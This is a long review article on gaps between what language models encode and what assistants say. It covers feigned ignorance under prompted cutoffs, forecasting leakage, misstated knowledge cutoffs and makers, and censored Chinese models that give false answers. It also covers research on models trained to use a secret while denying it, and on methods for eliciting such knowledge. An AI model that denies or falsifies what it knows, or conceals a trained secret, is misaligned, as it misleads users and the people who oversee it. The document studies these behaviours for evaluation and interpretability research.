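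In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) first checked that the model knew the events by asking it to date them. They kept 900 that it dated correctly, 100 from each century since the thirteenth. They then set a cutoff between zero and nine years before each event and asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred. The correct reply is no, which is feigned ignorance.

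Given a plain instruction, Llama-3.3-70B answered "no" 72.0% of the time. When Asai and colleagues had it first write two short statements, one restating its cutoff and one recalling relevant facts with their years, the rate rose to 89.5%. The improvement is hard to interpret because "no" was correct at all ten cutoffs, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%.

At these rates, a denial under a prompted cutoff reveals little about whether the network encodes an event. Suppose a network with no record of the event would always produce a denial. The probability of a denial is then 0.72 to 0.90 if the network encodes the event and 1 if it does not. An observer who initially put the chance that the network encodes the event at 50% would lower it only to between 42% and 47% after a denial.

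The two statements also helped on the counterfactual questions, raising GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking it to think step by step instead lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because open-ended reasoning brings up the later facts. GPT-4o did far better here than in the original study, even with the same instruction and a comparable score (56.7% against 14.4%). Part of the difference may be because Asai and colleagues had dropped questions that some models got wrong without a cutoff, and such differences make it unsafe to compare success rates across studies.

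Models also tend to leak less when the cutoff is further before the event. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapted questions from *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that had found leaks in GPT, Gemini and Claude models. On average, models gave the true outcome 40.0% of the time when the cutoff was one day before the event, 32.5% at 14 days and 27.9% at 30 days. The average covers 15 combinations of model and method, including models trained not to leak, and results varied widely among them. GPT-5.4 fell from 49.6% to 7.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 44.0% to 40.5%.

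Some of this may not be leakage. Ding and colleagues counted every correct prediction as a leak, without subtracting a guessing baseline, and many outcomes are easy to predict the day before. GPT-5.4's steep fall could be explained by many of its one-day "leaks" being good guesses, but Gemini's nearly constant rate is harder to explain that way.

Wording also changed the results. "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" produced fewer leaks than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and either instruction worked better before the question than after it. Ding and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the phrasing and do not check each fact against the date. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to criticise answers that broke a cutoff, and its leakage on these questions fell from 76.8% to 0.75%. A refusal counts as no leak, so a low leakage rate doesn't mean the answers were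 useful. In encyclopedia-style text, the share of claims that leaked fell less, from 21.8% to 14.0%, and accuracy rose slightly.

### Why indirect questions are harder

To answer a direct question under a cutoff, a model only has to detect that its usual answer is too recent and then give an older one or decline. For example, its weights encode both Joe Biden and Donald Trump as US presidents, along with their dates in office.

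The Tokyo question takes more steps. The Games took place in 2021 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, which the question does not mention. A model that misses this connection will answer 2021. To answer as if it were 2018, the model has to recognise that the 2021 date depends on later events, set those events aside, and reason from what people knew in 2018. The last summer Games were in 2016 and they take place every four years, so the next would be in 2020.

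A fact learned in training can also affect many other answers, and the weights don't necessarily record which ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the training text had no dates. Even with dates, the model has to work out which facts it may use each time, because that depends on the cutoff in the prompt.

Models trained to reason at length did better on these questions. In Gao and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%, against 14% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17% for GPT-4o. But a model can give the same answer as an ignorant person while still using what it knows, and a two-option question will not always reveal this.

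### Leaks that no single answer shows

Forecasts make such influence measurable. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower is better. Suppose someone who doesn't know the outcome would give an event a 20% chance, and it happened. Their score would be 0.64. A model that knows the outcome might forecast 50% and score 0.25. A forecast of 50% wouldn't look suspicious, but the advantage adds up over hundreds of questions.

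Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Some questions had been settled before every model's real cutoff, and the rest were settled after every cutoff. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap in performance between the two groups of questions. If the instruction had fully worked, the models would have done equally well on both.

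The later questions were only slightly harder, judging by human forecasters, who scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one. Another check used questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's real cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although they did about equally well on questions that were new to both.

The models' written reasoning gave little sign that they were using later knowledge. Among models trained to reason, 98.8% of the reasoning texts contained no reference to anything after the cutoff, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, cited a base rate of 10 to 20% for ceasefires within a year, then gave a 4% chance of a Russia–Ukraine ceasefire by January 2024, which did not happen. This forecast alone doesn't prove that the model used later knowledge,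 because a careful forecaster might also have gone below the base rate.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, found a similar influence on opinions. They had models play survey respondents and rate obscure real products and organisations on a seven-point scale. For comparison, they paired each one with a made-up item that had a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. The network has learned nothing about the made-up items, so their ratings show how it treats unfamiliar items.

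In 96 questions to each of two models, the prompt said that the respondent had never heard of an item, and the respondent always denied knowing it. Across five models, respondents told the same thing still rated real items with a good record 0.32 points above their twins, and household chemicals with documented hazards 0.57 points below theirs. This suggests that the ratings reflected more than a vague sense of familiarity. The matching was imperfect, so some of the difference may come from the names themselves. If the twins are a fair comparison, the network's knowledge affected the ratings given by characters who had just denied having it.

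A model trained only on old text doesn't need to be told to ignore later events. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose training text stops in that year. Talkie, a larger model discussed in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. Its developers avoided using modern AI tools to transcribe the scanned pages because these tools can insert present-day facts. Such models can show how a model answers when it doesn't know about later events, although they differ from current models in many ways besides the dates of their training text.

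### Noticing a mistake about the character's life

A user's question may also contain a false or anachronistic claim. In *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025) wrote 990 such questions for nine well-known characters, two for each of 495 true statements about their lives. One question in each pair contained an error the character should correct, such as the wrong year for Isaac Newton's degree. The other mentioned something the character could not know, so the character should express confusion or refuse to answer. One such question asked Martin Luther King Jr. whether his father was Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language.

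None of the 21 models handled more than 65% of either kind correctly. Llama3-70B did best on things the character could not know, at 65.0%, but caught only 32.7% of the errors the character should have corrected.

A reply that breaks character is better evidence of what the model knows when it includes facts that were not in the question. GPT-3.5, playing Newton, denied sharing credit for calculus with Marie Curie and added that she had made important contributions to physics and chemistry. The question had called her a brilliant scientist but had not named her fields, so those probably came from the weights. Llama3-8B, playing King, denied being the son of the creator of Python, which is not good evidence of encoded knowledge because it only repeated a description from the question.

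The two kinds of mistake also responded to different remedies. Showing Llama3-8B a few examples of good replies raised its score on things the character could not know from 58% to 79%, but raised its score on ordinary errors only from 27% to 28%. Giving it relevant Wikipedia passages raised its score on ordinary errors to 49%. So when a character accepts a wrong date, the model may not have recalled the right one, whereas accepting an anachronism is more often a failure to apply the limits of the role.

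### People pretending not to know

Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, tested the same kind of pretence in 1,001 adults. Half played Battleship, searching a grid for hidden ships, and half played Hangman, guessing a word letter by letter. Each person played five ordinary games and five with the solution on the screen. In the games with the solution shown, they earned a bonus for playing as if they couldn't see it.

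Other participants then watched replays and tried to pick out the pretenders. They were right 51% of the time in both games, no better than chance.

The pretenders reproduced fairly subtle behaviour. In Battleship, a player who hits two adjacent cells may have sunk a two-cell boat or found part of the three-cell submarine. Real players checked for the rest of the submarine 52% of the time if they had not yet sunk it, and 4% if they had. Pretenders could see that there was nothing to find, but they still checked 22% of the time if the submarine had not yet been sunk, and 4% if it had.

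Statistical analysis did find differences between pretend and real games. The number of misses varied less from game to game when players were pretending. Battleship pretenders also exaggerated the difference in speed between successful and unsuccessful guesses. A simple classifier based on each game's typical decision time, the quality of its guesses, and the number of guesses that made no sense identified pretence with 72% accuracy in Battleship and 60% in Hangman, compared with 50% by chance.

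Mazor and colleagues think people were acting out a simplified picture of their own play, and that knowing the solution explains little of the difference. Language models tend to answer too accurately when they play someone who knows less. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" Is Not Enough* (2026), five models told to answer as Norwegian fifth-graders got 96 to 97% of questions right, while real pupils got 69%. The comparison with Mazor and colleagues' players is loose, because the players had seen the solution moments earlier and the models had learned their facts in training.

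People also struggled to imagine which answer would have occurred to them if they hadn't known the right one. Shown a half-finished Hangman puzzle for a fruit, "_A_A_A", 90% of players who didn't know the word guessed B or N, the missing letters of BANANA. Only 29% did so among players who had been told the word was PAPAYA and were pretending not to know it. Many of the pretenders avoided P, as someone who didn't know the word might, but they didn't realise that they would have thought of BANANA.

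## Assistants that misstate their knowledge cutoff or their maker

An assistant can misreport what the network knows even when nobody has asked it to pretend. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B gives September 2021 as its knowledge cutoff, while OpenAI states July 2024. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, tested the model on dated news and found that its scores dropped for news from September 2023.

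The stated cutoff is the date the developer publishes, and the self-reported cutoff is the date the assistant gives when a user asks. The measured cutoff is the date after which a model does much worse on questions about later events. A developer knows when it stopped collecting training text, but the assistant has no record of this. People wrote most of that text before the model existed, so it is unlikely to include the model's cutoff. The assistant has to repeat a date from post-training or the system prompt, or guess.

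### Facts an assistant disclaims and then gets right

A single cutoff date only roughly describes what a model knows, so Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked about individual facts in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*. They collected 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026: monthly economic figures such as inflation, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. One question asked the model to pick the right value from three or four options. A separate question listed each value twice, once as known and once as a guess, so the model's choice also showed whether it claimed to know the answer.

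Some of these facts are easy to guess. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, and repeating the previous month's value correctly answered 47% of the numerical questions. Qian and colleagues dropped those numerical questions from the accuracy score. For rate decisions, they averaged the accuracies for rises, cuts and no change, so a model that always answered "unchanged" would score one third. These controls left 1,340 facts and a guessing baseline of about 27%.

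| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |

(The "claims to know" column covers all 2,226 facts and the others cover the 1,340.)

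The gap between what GPT-5 claimed to know and what it got right was widest for share prices, where it claimed to know 5% and got 59% right. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then correctly picked 55.51 dollars as its guess. The small Qwen model erred in the other direction, claiming to know 69% of the facts while scoring only 10 points above the guessing baseline.

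GPT-5's 61% combines facts from before and after its measured cutoff, which fell in the third quarter of 2024. It disclaimed all the later facts and got 33% of them right, not much better than guessing. It disclaimed 46% of the earlier facts and got 75% of those right.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much a denial from GPT-5 lowers the probability that the network knows a fact. Suppose the network either knows a fact or guesses, and its guesses are right 33% of the time, as they were for the later facts. If k is the share of disclaimed earlier facts that it knew, then k + (1 − k) × 0.33 = 0.75, so k is about 63%. The same calculation for all the earlier facts gives about 79%. A denial therefore lowered the probability only from 79% to 63%. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because a model that remembers the surrounding months can estimate a missing value fairly well, and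 the controls remove only the simplest way of doing that.

Llama-3.3-70B's denials were more informative than GPT-5's, even though GPT-5 knew far more. When Llama denied knowing a fact from before its measured cutoff, it answered correctly 31% of the time, which is close to guessing.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) suggests a possible reason for such denials. Models had to choose which of two names they recognised better. Their rankings correlated with how widely other models knew the names (about 0.6), but hardly at all with their own record on names they demonstrably knew. If models judge facts in the same way, GPT-5 may deny knowing an old share price because few people remember such prices, even if the price is stored in its weights.

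When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as of an earlier date, its claims of knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed.

### Measuring a cutoff from dated questions

Qian and colleagues estimated a model's cutoff as the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stayed above a threshold. The threshold was halfway between the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020 and the accuracy expected from guessing. For GPT-5, this estimate matched OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know facts up to early 2023. Both Meta and the assistant give December 2023 as its cutoff.

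LLMLagBench uses news instead of figures. Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them, and selected 1,713 by hand, or about seven a week. They wanted questions whose answers nobody could have predicted, such as who was shot dead outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024, and rejected ones like the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. They instructed each model to write "I don't know" if it did not know. A second language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it matched the correct one, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human raters on 500 questions.

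Pęzik and colleagues then put the scores in date order and searched for sudden drops with an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time). PELT divides a sequence into segments and measures how far the scores lie from the average of their own segment. Extra cuts always improve the fit, so the algorithm charges a fixed penalty for each one. In its usual form for detecting shifts in an average, it finds the cuts that minimise

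sum of squared distances from segment averages + penalty × number of cuts

Suppose the answers to eight questions, in date order, score 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0, 1. Their average is 1, and the squared distances from it add up to 6. A cut after the fourth score gives averages of 1.75 and 0.25, and the squared distances from these add up to 1.5. If the penalty for each cut is 1, this cut is worth making because it reduces the total by 4.5, while any further cut would reduce it by less than 1. The estimated cutoff then lies between the dates of the fourth and fifth questions.

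Since nobody has to fix the number of cuts in advance, a model can have more than one measured cutoff.

| Model | Developer states | Assistant reports | LLMLagBench finds drops in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
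| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | no date | July 2024 | July 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023 and September 2023 |

DeepSeek-R1-0528's self-reported cutoff matches the test result, while Grok-4's is at least a year too early. (Pęzik and colleagues' table gives Grok-4's as October 2023, but their text gives November.) Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events up to December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suspect its developer added a limited amount of newer text in a later stage of training.

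GPT-OSS-120B averaged only 0.72 points before its drop and 0.19 after it. OpenAI's stated date could still be correct if the training data included some text from 2024 and the model retained little of it.

Both projects tested Llama-3.3-70B, but their estimates of when its knowledge ends differ by about two years. One likely reason is that exact monthly figures are harder for a model to retain than news stories, so a cutoff measured on one kind of fact may not hold for another. The results also depend on the choice of threshold. When Qian and colleagues lowered theirs, the gap between the end of GPT-4o's knowledge and the end of its claims grew from one quarter to six quarters.

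### A denial that changed with the system prompt

Scores can also drop because the assistant refuses to answer. Post-training may teach it to say "I don't know" about anything after its stated cutoff, even if the network has learned some later information. Pęzik and colleagues therefore tracked refusals too. GPT-4o declined 99% of their questions about events after October 2023. Its three dates agree, but that doesn't establish that the network's knowledge ends there.

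Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked the same version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Chinese president Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When they added the system prompt "Your knowledge cutoff is November 2023" and repeated the question, GPT-4o correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco. The meeting was announced on 8 November, after the stated cutoff.

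The network may have learned about the meeting from text newer than its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues point out that a stated cutoff may cover only the text used for prediction training, while the data on users' preferences that developers collect later can contain newer information. If so, the assistant feigned ignorance in its first reply and stopped when the system prompt moved the date.

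But GPT-4o could also have guessed. In October, the press was already discussing a possible visit by Xi, and Paleka and colleagues say the model might have picked 15 November as the most likely date, so they do not count the answer as a confirmed leak. The new system prompt also placed November in the past, so a model that only expected a meeting might describe it as having happened. GPT-4o's reply did mention "a planned meeting" before saying that the two had met.

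If a network without the later news would give the right date one time in three under this prompt, the likelihood ratio from a right answer is at most 3, and an observer who started at even odds should end no more than 75% confident that the network has the news. A better test would cover more events, including November events that nobody foresaw and plausible meetings that never took place. A model that fills in likely events would report some of the meetings that never happened and miss the unforeseen events.

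System prompts can also supply recent facts. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's knowledge cutoff was November 2024. A user who saw only the assistant's answer might have thought the model had learned this fact in training.

### Old pages in new training data

Researchers who can see a network's probabilities don't have to rely on what the assistant is willing to say. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, used perplexity, which measures how badly a network predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

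perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

A network that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Better predictions bring perplexity closer to 1.

Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. They defined a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia as the month whose versions it predicted best. For three kinds of model trained on the Pile, a public dataset, this was March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. The RedPajama models were trained on a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but they predicted the versions from mid-2019 best.

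The cause was old text in the web crawls that made up most of RedPajama's training data. A crawl from 2023 still picks up copies of Wikipedia pages that other sites made years earlier. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the RedPajama data were versions from before 2023. The software that developers use to remove duplicates missed many of them. In one dataset, Cheng and colleagues found two copies of a page that differed only in their spacing. So an old version of a page could appear many times in training while the newest version appeared once.

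A stated cutoff gives the date of the newest training text, but the network may have learned about a particular subject mostly from older text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) looked at 18 facts whose correct answers change over the years. One small model was up to date on some and years behind on others.

Some self-reported cutoffs may also come from old text. GPT-OSS-120B gives September 2021, which is the stated cutoff of the much older GPT-3.5. OpenChat 3.5, from another developer, also reports September 2021, although LLMLagBench found that its knowledge of events extended to January 2023. Many web pages quote early ChatGPT replies that mention September 2021, and later models may be repeating them.

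### Assistants that name another company

Some assistants also identify themselves by another model's name or maker. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes two early cases. Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it, and Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin when users asked in Chinese. Li and colleagues asked 27 models 77 questions about identity, and seven of the models (26%) gave confused answers. By then, Spark gave its own name every time.

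The problem persisted in *Just Ask* (2026), where 11 of 41 models (27%) claimed that another developer, most often OpenAI, had made them. The two studies used different models and questions, so their similar shares are weak evidence of whether the problem has become more or less common.

Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, used indirect questions. In one of their 12 prompts, the user plays a detective in a "low-budget tech noir film" who is tracing the model's origins, and asks which organisation the detective would point to. If the model evaded the question, they asked up to three follow-up questions, each more direct than the last. Across 16 models, the share of conversations in which the model stated a wrong identity in the first person ranged from 0% to 82%. Most models that named the wrong company named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

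The exact rates are uncertain because a model may make things up when it writes a fictional scene. Krishna and Jain scored hedged or fictional claims separately, but their judge was another language model that did not consistently distinguish these claims from others, and they had no human annotations to check it against. Still, the differences between versions are too large to dismiss. The rate fell from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus, and from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6.

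Models working as software agents make similar mistakes. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports 16,925 cases in which one of 15 models had to give its name to another program. In 7,854 of them (46%), the model gave a different model's name. Six of the ten most common false names belonged to models no longer in service.

### How training and prompts produce a wrong name

A network may encode that Alibaba makes Qwen without encoding that the assistant it is writing as is Qwen. Prediction training can't easily teach it the second fact, because most of the training text is older than the model. The text does contain a lot about ChatGPT, including conversations in which it introduces itself, so if a user asks an assistant who made it, "OpenAI" may be the most probable continuation. Li and colleagues give this as a main cause of identity confusion when later training does not correct it.

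Developers can correct a misstated identity in post-training with dialogues in which the assistant gives its correct name. This may work only for the wordings and languages in those dialogues, which would fit both Gemini's claim in Chinese and the success of the detective prompt. Krishna and Jain suggest that better training of this kind explains the improvement in Qwen and Kimi, but they have not confirmed it.

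The system prompt can override both kinds of training. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found this by accident in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to write one of two model names after each. On its public website, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Claude's for 90% of the words. Through OpenAI's programming interface for developers, the figure was 51%, which is close to chance.

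The website adds a system prompt that, according to GPT-4o, begins by identifying the model as ChatGPT. The programming interface leaves the system prompt to the customer. When Lehr and colleagues added a line there identifying the model as ChatGPT, the preference for GPT returned, at 91%, but it fell to 0.4% when the line identified the model as Claude. GPT-4o also matched words such as "I" and "mine" with GPT 99% of the time under the true name and 0.1% of the time under the false one.

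When asked "Which version of Claude are you?" without a system prompt, both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash said they were Claude 2.0. The question suggested the name, so the answers are weak evidence of what the models would have called themselves without that suggestion.

*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) examined services that resell access to models and may secretly substitute a different one. DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations. When a system prompt assigned a name, every substitute model gave that name as its own. The paper concludes that self-reports of identity are "useless in either direction". Qian and colleagues excluded one model from their tests because they could not verify which model the service was running.

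### Why a wrong name does not prove copying

When a model identifies itself as a competitor's, people often suspect that its developer copied the competitor. In Li and colleagues' survey of 208 users, 30% thought the most likely cause was that the model was plagiarised from another, and 36% blamed incorrect information in the training data.

An assistant that calls itself Claude or ChatGPT when it is neither may have been distilled from that model. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and those outputs may include the other model's name. Krishna and Jain cite a large-scale attempt to distill Anthropic's models, which the company reported in 2026. But a model trained on ordinary web text might also give the wrong name, because the web is full of mentions of Claude and ChatGPT. The likelihood ratio may therefore be close to 1, which would make the wrong name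 weak evidence of distillation. Krishna and Jain describe their results as correlative and not as concrete evidence.

Some false names are also hard to explain by copying. Li and colleagues mention cases in which GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3, a model from the same company. In *Just Ask*, some models named different developers depending on how the researchers asked.

Li and colleagues tried to test for copying by comparing how often models used each part of speech when answering the same questions. Different sizes of GPT-2 gave similar results, while the confused models differed markedly from the models they claimed to be. They concluded that the confusion came from hallucination rather than copying. The difference is reasonable evidence that the developers had not just relabeled someone else's model. It is weaker evidence against distillation, because a model trained partly on another's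 replies could still write in a different style.

A correct name doesn't rule out copying either, because a developer could distil a competitor's model and then add a few dialogues that teach the assistant its own name. The fall from 74% to 14% between versions of Qwen is therefore no evidence of how either version acquired its other abilities.

Habits that nobody deliberately trained may identify a model better than the name it gives. *Contagious Fingerprints* asked models for coin flips, digits and other random choices, which they answer in characteristic patterns, and those patterns revealed the substitute model in every session. But the reference answers have to come from comparable conversations. When a standard statistical test used answers from fresh conversations as its reference, it wrongly rejected the genuine model in 55 to 100% of trials once a conversation was under way.

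## Assistants that deny facts the model can state in another voice

GPT-5 denied knowing many share prices that its weights probably encode, although nobody seems to have trained it to do so. Other denials are deliberate. Chinese law requires companies to filter political content, and chat models from Chinese developers often refuse, deflect or falsely answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

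A company can also censor a model with an external filter that blocks certain exchanges, and a blocked answer is not evidence about the weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that at least one model's censorship comes from training. DeepSeek's R1 model censored political questions in more than one language, and models distilled from it inherited this behavior.

### Ninety questions on censored subjects

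In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models whose weights anyone can download and run without a company's filter. When they asked Alibaba's Qwen3-32B how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur traditions, it replied that the Chinese government had always protected and promoted those traditions. But the model occasionally answered questions about the Uyghurs truthfully.

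These occasional correct answers are the main evidence that the network encodes the facts, because specific names and dates are hard to get right by chance when the question doesn't supply them.

To build a test from this, Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Tibet, the Great Leap Forward and the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy. Casademunt and colleagues kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, using ten to tune their methods and the other 90 for the test.

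A refusal scored 50 out of 100 and a false claim close to 0, so this selection favoured questions that Qwen3-32B answered falsely over questions it declined to answer. The results therefore don't show how often the model is wrong about China in general. Selecting for low accuracy may also have brought in some questions whose answers the network never learned.

The reference facts came from GPT-4.1-mini, which does not censor these subjects. It answered each question 20 times, GPT-5.2 split the answers into single claims, and software merged near-duplicates. A claim counted as a fact if it appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and Gemini 3 Flash also judged it correct. This left more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. An error shared by GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3 Flash would count as a fact, but that is less likely for events as widely reported as these.

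Each censored model then answered every question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash scored each answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and recorded whether it stated, omitted or contradicted each fact. In its normal assistant role, Qwen3-32B stated 45% of the facts in an average answer. Across all ten answers, it stated 69% of the facts more often than it contradicted them. So a user can learn much of what a single answer omits or denies just by repeating the question to the same assistant.

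### Answers from an "unbiased" speaker

Casademunt and colleagues also had the models continue plain text, outside the chat format, in the voice of a speaker described as unbiased. The text contained the question but none of the reference facts.

| Model | Speaker | Score | Facts stated | Answers that contradict a fact | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Assistant | 43 | 45% | 37% | 6% |
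| Qwen3-32B | "Unbiased" | 63 | 54% | 17% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Assistant | 17 | 14% | 45% | 18% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | "Unbiased" | 35 | 29% | 29% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Assistant | 15 | 15% | 38% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | "Unbiased" | 83 | 62% | 6% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Assistant | 27 | 25% | 44% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | "Unbiased" | 76 | 53% | 14% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (uncensored) | Assistant | 94 | 82% | 4% | 0% |

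Both rows for each model come from the same weights. DeepSeek-R1's assistant stated 15% of the facts and its unbiased speaker stated 62%, so the network contained most of the facts the assistant left out.

Length alone can't explain why the share of Qwen3-32B's answers that contradicted a fact fell by more than half with the unbiased speaker. That speaker tended to write at length, which gives it more room to mention facts but also more room to make false claims.

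It is less clear that changing the speaker made the difference, because the format changed too. The assistant also stated more of the facts in its own voice when the sensitive question came late in a conversation about other things. It stated 72% of them for Qwen3-32B and 74% for DeepSeek-R1, more than the unbiased speaker did. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the censorship training may have less effect in longer conversations. If so, the assistant's denials depend on circumstances, such as whether the sensitive question comes at the start of a chat.

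Testing only one alternative speaker can underestimate what a model knows. Over ten answers, the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B's assistant supplied 26% of the facts and its unbiased speaker supplied 61%. After further training on honest answers to questions about other subjects, the assistant supplied 73%. The training examples did not cover the censored subjects, so they could not have taught the model these facts. Casademunt and colleagues also found that such training generally worked better when the censored models had written the examples themselves, which makes it unlikely that the facts came from a Western model.

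The text a reasoning model writes before its answer can be another voice. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek's reasoning with its final answers and found that they diverged most on politically sensitive prompts, particularly those that mentioned the Chinese government or used language that could mobilise people. Turning reasoning on does not by itself make a model more truthful. Qwen3-32B scored 42 with reasoning and 43 without it.

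No method removed all the false answers. The 6% that remained for DeepSeek-R1's unbiased speaker is close to GPT-4.1-mini's 4%, so ordinary error could account for most of it. The 17% for Qwen3-32B is harder to interpret because it may come from a mix of leftover censorship, ignorance and invention.

### Judging an answer without admitting to it

The censored models could also recognise many of their own false answers. Casademunt and colleagues showed each model its earlier answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate, unbiased and not evasive. In a separate test, they asked the assistant right after it answered whether it had said anything inaccurate or biased.

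Balanced accuracy averages the share of false answers that the judge flags and the share of truthful answers that it passes. Guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | False answers flagged | Truthful answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, as if another model's answer | 81% | 8% | 86% |
| Qwen3-32B, about its own last answer | 78% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, on Qwen3-32B's answers | 90% | 6% | 92% |
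| Qwen3-VL-8B, as if another model's answer | 96% | 29% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, about its own last answer | 21% | 52% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, on Qwen3-VL-8B's answers | 99% | 7% | 96% |

Qwen3-VL-8B flagged 96% of its false answers when they seemed to be someone else's, but only 21% when they were its own. It was also more likely to call its own answer false when the answer was true than when it was false. An assistant standing by its answer is therefore poor evidence that the network has no information contradicting it.

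Passing this test requires less than stating the missing fact. Many censored answers share a recognisable official style, with phrases about safeguarding stability and handling matters according to law, so a model could mark them as biased or evasive without knowing what really happened. Casademunt and colleagues also made the main test easier by leaving out answers that were partly right and partly wrong, although other ways of classifying the answers gave similar results.

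Linear probes trained on unrelated examples also separated the two kinds of answer, with a balanced accuracy of 71% for Qwen3-32B and 83% for Qwen3-VL-8B. This is some evidence that the activations carry a signal of falsehood while the assistant makes the false claim.

### Models trained to use a secret and deny it

Nobody has a list of the facts stored in Qwen3's weights. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* by training test models with secrets they chose.

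In one set-up, researchers trained one copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B to treat every user as a woman and a second copy to treat every user as a man. The 500 main training examples were first-person questions whose best answer depends on the user's sex, such as how much iron to eat each day. The first copy learned to recommend 18 milligrams and the second 8. Another 150 examples taught the assistant to decline to answer when users ask about their own gender. None of the examples stated the user's sex, so the model had to infer it from the pattern. It learned an assumption about users in general, since it has no information about any real person.

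To check that each model had learned its secret, Cywiński and colleagues wrote 400 questions with two possible answers, one right for a woman and the other for a man. One question was which pair of sex chromosomes the user has. The original Gemma model did no better than chance. The trained models did about as well as the original did when its prompt stated the user's gender.

That is good evidence that the training changed more than the wording of a few replies, but some test questions were close to the training examples. One was about the user's recommended daily iron intake, which is also the subject of a training example that Cywiński and colleagues published.

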